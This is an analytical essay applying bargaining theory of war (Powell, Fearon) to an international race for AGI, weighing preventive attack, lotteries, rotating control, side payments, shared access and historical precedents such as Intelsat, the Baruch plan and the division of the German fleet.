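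A leader that is certain to win can take the whole stream only if fighting destroys none of it. If fighting would destroy a fifth, the leader can secure only four fifths, and the follower can safely keep the remaining fifth. In general, the loser can keep as much as the winner would lose by fighting.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, whose holder can get what it wants while losing almost nothing. Only an overwhelming advantage makes the prize in effect wholly indivisible. If the United States had a decisive but not overwhelming advantage, it might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own rapid growth and reduce trade, or because a few surviving Chinese weapons could destroy American cities. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser would always be able to do such damage, the loser could also keep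 much of the prize.

A similar problem could arise inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Those people, who might belong to a company or to one part of the national security establishment, would be much better placed to carry out a coup. A foreign government that accepted a democracy's promise to share would therefore also be trusting whoever ended up controlling the AI, and the democracy's own citizens would have to do the same.

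### Would a rival attack first?

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney argues that governments could tolerate a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would not dominate other countries and would share the new abundance with them. They would find this far more attractive than a nuclear war. But the usual penalties for breaking a treaty, such as lost trade and military cooperation, only slightly restrain states now, and would not restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage at all. Delaney thinks that a state that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. Its rivals could therefore have a strong self-interested case for going to war beforehand.

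Delaney presents this problem as essentially the reason Hendrycks and colleagues expect preventive sabotage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite Powell on the same problem and look for ways the United States could make a promise of restraint credible.

Two readers disagreed in comments under Delaney's essay. One had spent some time on the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because it would be so hard to eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate, and expected governments to be sceptical too. The other thought that even a superintelligence would look like a harmless commercial product from outside, and that its military uses would spread gradually and quietly, more like computers than nuclear weapons.

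Powell's general condition allows for shifts that may not happen, so it can show how much the first disagreement matters. Suppose AGI gives the leader total dominance with probability q and otherwise leaves the two sides evenly matched. Without dominance, the leader can still secure 4 by force, which leaves up to 6 for the follower. The leader's best credible offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 × (1 − q) on average. If q is 10 per cent, the offer is worth 5.86 and the follower accepts. If q is 50 per cent, it is worth 3.7 and the follower fights. The turning point is about 44 per cent, so with these numbers Delaney would predict war and the reader would predict peace.

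But the result depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If it destroyed 60 per cent of the stream instead of 20, the follower could secure only 2 by fighting, and fighting would be worthwhile only if q were above 86 per cent. If it destroyed more than 80 per cent, the follower would do better to take today's flow and submit. A war between nuclear powers could easily be that destructive. Even if Delaney's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage is right, it does not by itself make a full-scale war rational, though it better supports attacks that the attacker expects to stay limited.

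Rendall and colleagues partly share the second reader's doubt about what governments would notice. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. But Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

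Delaney accepts that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, but expects Chinese intelligence agencies to follow American progress closely. If AI took months or years to go from automating research to superintelligence, China would probably have time to react. Failing to notice would not help China much, because although it would then have no reason to attack, it would also have no reason to bargain while it still had leverage.

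Katzke and Futerman argue against racing because it could provoke an attack. They observe that Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

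Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without much risk of this.

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat them.
- It might conceal its progress. But rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers, and could probably steal information from the project itself.
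- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning. But this requires a very close race, in which the leader could not afford to slow down for safety.

Good security makes the problem worse in one respect, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the project's results have more reason to attack.

This is a strong reply to people who want to race because they fear losing. It is weaker against a government that wants superintelligence for the wealth or dominance it might bring, since it would gladly race a rival that had not noticed. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. This is some evidence that people playing the part of a government find the logic compelling, although the players did not risk the losses of a real war.

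### What makes an attack more or less likely

Burdette and Demelash, writing for the research organisation RAND, agree that AGI could create pressure for preventive attack but judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from their study:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
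- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how far leaders believe that conflict with the rival, or excessive demands from it, is inevitable.

The first variable is close to what Powell's condition measures. Burdette and Demelash think the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders can hope to catch up and have less reason to use force. The example where the leader's odds rose in three steps shows the same effect.

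Given the next two variables, the worked example probably makes an attack look too attractive. In the example, fighting settles the matter for good. In practice, an attack on data centres might only delay the leader, and the follower would face the same problem again once the leader had rebuilt. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could eliminate a rival's programme, and are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough.

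Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks even harder. If AGI requires very large amounts of computing, states could spread it over many hardened data centres so that no small group of sites was essential. In Powell's terms, this lowers M2(t), the amount the follower can secure by fighting now, so a smaller offer can keep the peace. But this leaves the follower worse off, because it loses the threat that had forced the leader to offer more.

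Powell's condition leaves out the fourth variable because it assumes that a leader will take whatever it can. A follower might instead believe that the leader could keep a promise to share. Suppose the leader promises half of the stream from today onwards and gains total dominance in the next period. The follower gets 0.5 today, and its share of the future is worth another 4.5 if the leader keeps its promise. Fighting is worth 4, so the follower should accept if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the leader will keep its word. The follower needs less confidence when war is more destructive, and one third is enough if war would destroy 60 per cent of the stream.

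Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding and the low overall estimate. Powell's condition could explain the greater risk from a monopolist. A monopolist with a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 7.6 from fighting now. If its rival is about to draw level, the rival can credibly offer at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 6.4, so the monopolist attacks. The monopolist also has better odds than a follower trying to prevent a monopoly, which must attack at even odds or worse.

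The United States was in roughly the monopolist's position in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost too much, and wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". His government understood the argument for preventive war but never acted on it, though one case proves little.

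For a race that the United States is leading, Delaney estimates roughly a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, which implies a 42 per cent chance of serious attacks overall. Delaney also gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, so the whole sequence has about a 25 per cent chance.

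These figures seem hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's view, and Patell and Guest place their estimate at the low extreme of the debate. But Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and thinks China is much more likely to use the first two, so sabotage could be likely even if war is not. Delaney also says China might hold back because it could fear escalation or expect to catch up, because it would have no clear threshold for acting, and because physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would be a radical break with current practice.

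All these probabilities are judgements, and they could change quickly if leaders changed their minds about AGI. According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. A government that held only the first belief could still be deterred.

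## Drawing lots or taking turns

Powell showed that two states that cannot divide a prize would still do better to draw lots for it than to fight. Whether they could do this with a lead in AGI depends on what they draw lots for and what the loser can do afterward.

### What the rivals would draw for

The largest stake rivals could draw lots for is the right to build AGI first. The loser would have to stop training its most advanced models, and stop stealing or sabotaging the winner's, until the winner finished. If the first builder gains a decisive strategic advantage, this one draw would decide the whole contest between them.

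The rivals could instead build AGI together and draw lots for the right to host the project. The loser would close its competing project and send researchers abroad, but it would expect to share in the results. How much it lost would depend on whether the host could seize the site. The rivals could also draw lots for a smaller stake, such as a casting vote on the project's board. The loser would then keep its researchers, its ordinary votes and its share of the results, and would only have to accept some decisions it disliked.

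Somebody also has to set the odds. A coin toss is the obvious choice, and even a state that is ahead may accept one. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, the war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize to it, slightly less than the 0.5 it can expect from the toss. It should refuse the toss only if its chance of winning such a war is above 62.5 per cent. If the war would destroy half of the prize, it should accept the toss unless it is certain to win. The rivals could instead tie the odds to something they can count, such as each side's stock of AI chips, which the leader would find fairer. But then both governments would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the draw, which would start the race earlier.

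### Why the loser would break the deal

Suppose again that A and B are evenly matched and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. Before the draw, each side expects 0.5 from drawing lots and 0.4 from fighting, so both agree to draw. If A wins, B gets nothing, but its army and laboratories are as good as before. Until A's lead matures, B still expects 0.4 from fighting, so it breaks the deal. Both sides can foresee this, so the draw is worth no more to them than war.

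B will comply if A gives it at least 0.4. A is better off giving anything up to 0.6 than being attacked, because B's attack would leave each of them with only 0.4. But if A gives 0.4 and keeps 0.6, the lot has decided only who gets the extra 0.2, the share that war would have destroyed.

The same is true at other odds. To keep the peace, A needs at least p(1 − d) if it loses the draw, and B needs at least (1 − p)(1 − d) if it loses. These amounts add up to 1 − d, so the two sides can draw lots only for the remaining d. If war would destroy 60 per cent of the prize, each of two evenly matched sides needs a guaranteed 0.2, and they can draw lots for the other 0.6.

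The loser of a lottery between nuclear powers could contest the result without starting a war that could destroy nearly everything, so the danger of such a war may favour lotteries less than it seems to. If the loser could restart its project in secret, or sabotage the winner's, and this used up only a tenth of the prize's value, each side would need a guaranteed 0.45 of the prize, leaving only 0.1 to draw for.

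A lottery for the right to build first is in one respect harder to keep than a mutual pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two blocs that can keep an agreement or break it and restart the race. In this model, an agreement is most stable when breaking it first adds least to a bloc's chance of winning. An agreement that relies on verification may therefore be relatively stable even though it is easy to leave, because the other bloc can detect the breach and immediately leave too. A lottery lacks that protection. The loser has no chance of winning while it complies, so it is tempted to restart the race even if it gains no head start. The winner cannot respond by resuming its own project, because it never stopped.

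A promise to respect the result of the draw would not help much. Katzke and Futerman consider conditional commitments, in which one state binds itself to cooperate if the other does. A public statement is a weak form of this. They conclude that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, the rivals should not let the draw decide whether a state survives. A loser that was sure of keeping its independence might accept losing the other stakes.

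The alternative to paying B is to make it unable to contest the result. B won't disarm once it has lost, so both sides would have to disarm before the draw, while each still expects 0.5. They might place their most advanced chips under a third party's control until the draw. If this cut the loser's chance of winning a fight to 10 per cent, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to it, and a payment of that size would be enough to dissuade it. But B could also attack A's data centres with missiles or hackers, and a nuclear power is unlikely to give up its missiles so that the race can be settled by lot.

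If A paid B a lump sum up front, B could take it and attack anyway. If payment came later, A could refuse to pay once it was far ahead. To reduce both risks, they could exchange payment for disarmament in steps. If B receives 0.2 for giving up enough to halve its chance of winning, a fight is then worth 0.2 to B, and A still owes B 0.2 for giving up the rest. Smaller steps would leave less for either side to gain by cheating.

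A self-enforcing lottery must therefore divide the prize, disarm the loser, or do some of both. Between nuclear powers, it would probably have to rely mostly on dividing the prize.

### What made past draws hold

The Allies drew lots for the German fleet in 1945, but only after they had divided it. The US State Department's *Report by the Technical Subcommittee on Disposition of the German Navy* (1945) sets out the plan drafted at the Potsdam conference: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would each get a third of the surface fleet, and most of the submarines would be sunk. Each country could inspect German warships wherever they were, and all transfers had to be complete by 15 February 1946. The British and Americans wanted the three countries to keep at most 30 submarines in total, while the Soviets wanted about 30 for themselves. Each country got ten, The Evening Star (1946)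 reported.

Splitting the fleet into equal thirds left open who would get the *Prinz Eugen*, the most prominent German warship still afloat. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *The Navy's "Most Unwanted" Ship and the Instruments that Escaped its Fate* (2019), the Soviets wanted the cruiser, and the Americans had little use for it but didn't want the Soviets to have it. On 19 October 1945 a commission of the three powers divided the surface ships into three lists. Arthur Graubart, an American captain, proposed writing each list on a card, putting the cards in his hat and letting the Soviets draw first. They drew the list with the *Nürnberg*, an older and lighter cruiser. The Americans got the *Prinz Eugen* and used it as a target in the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll the next summer.

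The lists seem to have been roughly balanced. A contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *GERM FLEET REMNANTS*, lists no cruiser for Britain but 13 destroyers and torpedo boats, compared with ten for the Soviet Union and seven for the United States. A country unlucky in the draw still received about a third of the fleet, and no ship on the other lists was worth a quarrel between allies. This is close to the lottery that the arithmetic supports, in which the parties divide most of the prize and draw lots for the rest.

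Fearon gives the example of Mafia dons, who "apparently" avoided costly wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts to families. He does not explain why the losers accepted the results, but it was probably because there would always be another contract. Suppose a contract worth 1 comes up in every period, and each of two families discounts the future at 0.9 a period. A family that has just lost a draw gets nothing now but can expect 0.5 from each later draw, which is worth 4.5 in total today. If it fights over this contract and all later ones, it gets 0.4 each time, which is worth 4, so it does better to accept the loss. A draw for a decisive strategic advantage would not be repeated, so the loser could not expect to gain from later draws by accepting the result.

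Enforcement may also have helped. In *Conspiracy among the many*, Reuter and Gambetta (1996) studied the Mafia's role in legitimate industries in Sicily and the United States. They found that the most important protection that racketeers sold was the enforcement of agreements among independent firms to share out business. The firms paid for this and often benefited most from it. But this evidence concerns firms. Rival families, like rival states, may have had nobody above them to enforce their agreements.

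The European Union has drawn lots for the right to host a joint institution. In November 2017, Amsterdam and Milan tied 13–13 in a vote on which city should host the European Medicines Agency after Brexit, so the Estonian minister chairing the meeting drew lots. Amsterdam won, gaining about 900 jobs and considerable prestige. Italy's EU affairs minister compared the result to "losing a final on penalties", Baczynska reports in *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*.

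Italy and Milan went to court after it emerged that the agency's new building would not be ready until months after Britain was due to leave, The Independent reported. The judges dismissed their case in July 2022, but they gave the draw no legal force because the governments' choice was a political act that bound nobody, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, *Fixation du siège de l’EMA et de l’ELA* (2022). A later regulation had fixed the agency's seat, and the European Parliament would have been free to oppose it.

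So even among close partners, the loser tried to overturn the result. Italy went to court and had good reason to go no further, because it still had the benefit of the agency's work and the other benefits of membership. A state that lost the right to host a joint AGI project would be in a similar position only if it could rely on getting the project's results, but no court could make the host share them.

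### Taking turns

Rivals could take turns instead of drawing lots. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a period and 10 in total, as in the earlier example, and each side takes all of them in alternate periods. The side that goes first gets 5.26 and the other gets 4.74. Both do better than in a war at even odds, which is worth 4 to each. They could toss a coin for the first turn, since the loser would wait only one period.

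The difficulty comes at the handover, when the side whose turn is ending must wait. Keeping the agreement is then worth 4.74 to it. If its turn has left the balance of power unchanged, it could get only 4 by force, so it hands over. But if its turn has raised its chance of winning to 60 per cent, it could get 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 by force, so it refuses. The threshold is about 59 per cent. Longer turns make the agreement more fragile. If each lasts three periods, the threshold falls to about 53 per cent. If each lasts four, waiting is worth only 3.96, less than the 4 available by force, so the side due to go second would rather fight at once.

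If AI progress is speeding up, a turn at leading in AGI could shift the odds by far more than nine percentage points. The side that went first would have to promise to hand over power when it was strongest, and Powell expects a stronger side to break that kind of promise. Its rival would foresee this and fight over the first turn. Handing over the data centres would not restore the balance, because the outgoing side could keep copies of its models and everything its researchers had learned.

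Turns work better for parts of the prize that a holder can give back, such as the chair of a joint body. If the chair rotates every six months and its holder only runs meetings and speaks for the body, neither state becomes much stronger by holding it. But if the chair could order a large training run or release a model, one term might decide the race. The rivals could rotate the chair safely if they required both governments to approve any decision that the next chair could not reverse.

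France and Spain take turns governing Pheasant Island, in the river Bidassoa on their border, for six months each, according to EHNE's *Border, Belonging, and Circulations in the Pyrenees during the Modern Period*. A permanent border commission has handled disputes along the frontier since 1875. The Connexion dates the island's joint status to a treaty of 1856, with a convention on policing and courts in 1901. The arrangement has lasted, but the island is easy to give back. It is uninhabited and mostly covered with trees, and six months in charge gives neither country a means of keeping it or much reason to want to.

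### The race as a lottery

An unregulated race is already a kind of lottery. In the two-bloc model of *International Security Applications*, without an agreement, one side eventually wins a secure and dominant position, and neither knows beforehand which. But racing is more dangerous than drawing lots. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it would substantially increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

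In the example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drawing lots reduces expected losses mostly by removing the reason to hurry. When AGI is worth 20, the state that deploys it first expects to lose 12 and the other expects to lose 20, so two evenly matched racers each expect to lose 16. If they instead draw lots for the sole right to deploy AGI, and the loser respects the result, the winner has no rival to forestall. It therefore waits until AGI is worth more than 35, and neither state loses anything in the meantime.

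The draw does not make the winner consider the loser's safety when deciding whether to deploy. If AGI is worth 50, the winner expects to gain 12 by deploying it and the loser expects to lose 20, a combined expected loss of 8. This would give the loser even more reason to break the deal, unless the terms gave it some say over when the AI was safe enough to deploy.

A draw for the right to build also leaves each state with an even chance of living under its rival's dominance. People who favour racing mostly want to avoid that outcome, which gives them little reason to agree to a draw. *Against racing to AGI* points out that fear of a rival's dominance is as good a reason to cooperate as it is to race.

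The race has two practical advantages over a draw. The rivals don't have to agree on the odds. And if one of them gains a decisive lead, it can enforce the result, whereas the winner of a draw has to rely on its rival's promise to accept it.

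## Side payments and shared access

A lottery cannot settle more of the prize than a war would destroy, so a bargain over AGI would consist mostly of what the leader gives the follower. The leader could pay the follower before the lead matures, promise it a share of the later gains, or give it access to the technology itself.

In the earlier worked example, two evenly matched sides divide a stream worth 1 a period and 10 in total, and either could secure 4 by fighting now. If AGI will raise the leader's chance of winning a war to 95 per cent, the most the leader can credibly offer the follower is 3.16, which is less than 4, so the follower fights.

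A payment made now is credible because the follower will already have it when the balance shifts. But the 3.16 already includes everything the stream yields today, so the leader would have to cover the missing 0.84 with savings, territory or a loan. If AGI would bring total dominance, the shortfall is 3, which equals the whole stream for more than three further periods. A lender would advance that much only if it trusted the winner to repay, and it has no more reason to trust the winner than the follower does.

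A promised share can be far larger because it comes out of what AGI will produce. But it is subject to Powell's limit on credible offers, because nobody will believe that a winner will settle for less than it could take by force.

Shared access can reduce what the leader could later take by force. Suppose the leader lets the follower use its AI from today, and this holds the leader's later chance of winning a war to 80 per cent. The most it can credibly offer then rises to 4.24, and the follower accepts. If the leader gives 4, it keeps 6, much more than the 4 it could expect from a war. The leader gains by becoming less dominant because the follower can now believe its promises. But if the leader can withdraw access later, the follower has only its promise not to do so. Withdrawal would return the leader's chance of winning to 95 per cent, and a follower that foresees this will fight.

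### Giving away a source of power

A follower that gains access to AI becomes stronger and can demand more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem with two states, A and B, that divide a territory. In each period A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. The more territory A holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next period, so every concession B makes strengthens A for its next demand.

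Fearon proved that B will not fight over the first piece, even though it knows where concessions lead. The proof assumes that neither state loves risk, that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that A's chance of winning rises smoothly with its share. B compares fighting now with fighting one period later. If it waits, it loses a little land and strength but postpones the costs of war, and when the piece is small enough, B gains more from the delay than it loses.

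Let x be A's present share, y the share it demands, p(x) its chance of winning when it holds x, and c the cost of war to B. A demands the y that leaves B indifferent:

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c].

The left side is what B expects from fighting now. The right side is one peaceful period with the smaller share, followed by a war at worse odds. If A's chance of winning simply equals its share, so that p(x) = x, the solution is

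y = x + c(1 − δ)².

In the worked example, where δ is 0.9 and c is 1, A takes one per cent of the territory in each period. If the two start out equal, B falls to 49 per cent in the first period and has nothing left after 50. If territory had no effect on power, A would instead take ten per cent at once and then stop, leaving B with 40 per cent for ever. B's holdings are worth about 4 in total in both cases, the same as it could get from a war.

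Whether the slicing stops depends on how strongly territory affects the odds. Suppose an extra one per cent of territory adds only half a percentage point to A's chance of winning, which Fearon calls defence dominance. A's share then rises towards 70 per cent and settles there, because B's strength shrinks more slowly than its holdings and B becomes more willing to fight for what remains. If an extra one per cent of territory adds two percentage points (offence dominance), B is eliminated in about 26 periods. But if A began with less than 40 per cent in that case, A would have to make one concession after another, even though it makes all the offers.

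The peace can break down if one more piece of territory makes A's chances jump, as with the mountain pass mentioned earlier, or if the states can transfer territory only in lumps. However small the lumps are, a state that cares enough about the future will refuse to give one up. Refusal leads to war only if the other side would rather fight than live with the present division for ever. Lumps are therefore harmless when the division roughly matches the states' strength, and most dangerous when power is moderately out of balance.

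### Which access the leader can take back

In an AI race, the leader would make the concessions to a follower that might otherwise attack. The leader could share several things, which differ in the two respects that matter here.

| What the leader shares | How finely it can divide it | Whether it can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its models over the internet | By the query | At any time |
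| Remote use of its chips | By the hour | At any time |
| Chips delivered to the follower | By the chip | Only by force, though chips become outdated |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | One whole model at a time | Never, once the follower has a copy |

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, survey ways of sharing resources such as chips, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. They count the provider's power to adjust or withdraw remote computing as an advantage. For a follower worried about how the leader will behave later, that power is the main defect of remote computing. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leading AI state went back on its commitments, countries that had planned on the benefits could end up more dependent than before.

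Model weights have the opposite problem. Sharing them reassures the follower because the leader cannot take them back, but handing over a very capable model might shift the odds suddenly. The leader could make the shift smaller by sharing last year's model instead of this year's. It could also keep most of the chips, since each of these resources is worth less without the others, as Dennis and colleagues point out.

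Delivered chips come closest to Fearon's small steps, because the leader can hand over a few thousand at a time and watch what happens. Whether many such steps would lead to a stable balance depends on how much an extra one per cent of the world's chips raises a state's chance of prevailing, which nobody knows. If AI advances speed up further AI research, a small advantage between near equals could matter a great deal, which is Fearon's unstable case. The first small change might then upset a balance created by sharing chips equally.

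Sharing technology can also start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap and draws in a follower that would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose racing would use up resources worth 0.15 of the prize and give the follower a 10 per cent chance of winning. It would lose 0.05 on average, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30 per cent, it gains 0.15 on average by racing. A promised share of 0.2 for staying out would restrain it again, provided it is more than 75 per cent sure that the leader will hand over the share. The leader needs to share access to make its promise believable, and once it does, it may need that promise to keep the follower from racing.

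### Promises of money

The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues describe, relies only on a promise. AI companies would commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. A trust or an international body could distribute the money. A company would sign while the windfall was still hypothetical and the promise cost it little, and the contract would still bind it if the windfall came.

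A binding contract might restrain a company, but a government can change the law that makes the contract binding. The proposal is also meant to benefit people around the world, and it offers nothing specific to a rival government deciding whether to attack.

Even without AGI, such promises have a poor record. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that it planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors. Governments have also done badly at keeping cheaper promises. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded that target.

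Bostrom (2025) proposes letting outsiders buy a share of the gains from AGI in advance, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could invest in them. This would include rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others. Investors would gain as the companies became more valuable and paid dividends.

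Several arrangements would discourage the United States from seizing the winnings. It would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Powerful Americans would own shares, which would give them a personal interest in defending property rights. Some of the data centres would be in other countries, whose governments could take them over if the United States broke its word.

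Only the foreign data centres give outsiders something they physically hold. A share is just an entry in a register, and Bostrom notes that American regulators can already cap foreign stakes or restrict foreign investors' votes. Western governments also gave China reason to be wary when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The argument about powerful shareholders is stronger, since a government that depends on domestic investors has reason not to frighten them, but it is weaker if AGI ends that dependence.

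A 20 per cent stake may also be too small. Suppose, in the worked example, that AGI would bring the leader total dominance. A follower that received all of today's stream and a fifth of everything afterwards would get 1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, less than the 4 it could secure by fighting, even if it trusted the leader completely. If war would destroy 60 per cent of the stream, fighting is worth only 2, and the follower should accept the offer if it is at least 56 per cent sure that the dividends will continue.

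Bostrom does not expect equity to end the race. Even rivals that had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property might run their own projects. Their shares would give them a claim on profits but not the use of the most capable AI, which the United States might still refuse to sell them. Bostrom thinks shared ownership might make rivals' efforts less urgent, and could be enough to dissuade them if racing clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. The model's main appeal is that it resembles what already exists. The alternative of an American government project would shut out 95.8 per cent of the world's population.

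### Joint projects

A leader has at least once promised to give up control of an important technology and then done so. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States, which was far ahead in this technology, signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under these agreements, members invested capital and received returns, satellite service and free access to the technical information.

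The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. In return for these favourable terms, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT.

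The promise held, but under conditions that AGI might reverse. All parties had expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence that would have become harder to keep each year. It therefore didn't face Powell's problem, which arises when power shifts towards the side making the promise. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if AGI increased American dominance over time, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. The members were also allies, while the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a small rival system in 1971.

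Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founding members, all allies, would share 15 per cent. Later members could buy 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

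Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and the other half by population. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would get a little under 1 per cent of the project if every country qualified. It could buy a larger share by joining the project, which the proposal encourages.

To stop the United States from taking over, half of the data centres would be outside the country, leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut the data centres down, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These safeguards would protect the founders if they worked, but China would have no switch and no part of the weights. It would have to stop its own training first and then rely on the word of a coalition led by its rival. The first project to build superintelligence might choose to give power back, for instance by publishing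 its models, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* stresses that the choice would belong to the project.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a tougher bargain in 2024. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI "to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The coalition would hold the technology, and the quoted passage includes nothing that would stop it from ending those benefits.

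This might attract states that have no hope of leading the race, but it is a poor offer to China's government. According to the article, the coalition would later use the same technology to defeat censorship and help democratise its rivals, and a government is unlikely to accept as compensation something meant to end its rule. The coalition would also become dominant before it shared anything, and Powell's follower has most reason to fear that order of events.

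### The American offer of 1946

The United States made an offer of this kind to its main rival in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could contribute to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. All countries would share the civilian benefits. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

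The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the details of control. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The Americans also tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, which probably made agreement harder.

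The Soviet government also objected to losing its veto, to foreign control of part of its industry, and to an authority in which the United States and its friends would have had a majority. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent and was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

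The order might have mattered less if the United States had given up a few bombs as each stage of inspection began. But it had fewer than a dozen in the middle of 1946, and even without them its scientists would have known how to build more, an advantage it could share but not give up.

Stalin might also have refused any terms. He had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and a state that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept permanent controls. Neither explanation is encouraging for Forethought's offer to countries that stop training, which also asks the follower to give up its programme before it knows whether the leader will keep its word. But a follower that expected to fall behind for good would have a worse alternative to a deal than the Soviet Union had, and might accept terms that the Soviet Union refused.

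Dennis and colleagues prefer the example of Atoms for Peace, an American initiative of the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. It was mainly a bargain with countries that had no bombs, and it did not require the Soviet Union to give up the bombs it already had.

### Whether there will be enough for everyone

Forethought argues that agreement is easier when a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount. If AGI created that much wealth, states would find all these offers easier to accept, but only under a particular assumption about what states want.

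Suppose war gives the follower an even chance of ending up with four fifths of the world's wealth or with nothing. If it values wealth in proportion to the amount, it needs a 40 per cent share to keep the peace. If it values wealth in proportion to the square root of the amount, it needs 20 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the share the follower needs, but in both cases that share stays the same however rich the world becomes.

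Growth reduces the share the follower needs if the value of wealth levels off. Suppose an amount x is worth x/(x + 1), where x is measured in multiples of what the two sides together produce today, so that no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. With today's output the follower needs 29 per cent. If AGI multiplies output by ten, it needs 8 per cent. If AGI multiplies output by a hundred, it needs about 1 per cent, which is roughly the share China would get free under Forethought's plan.

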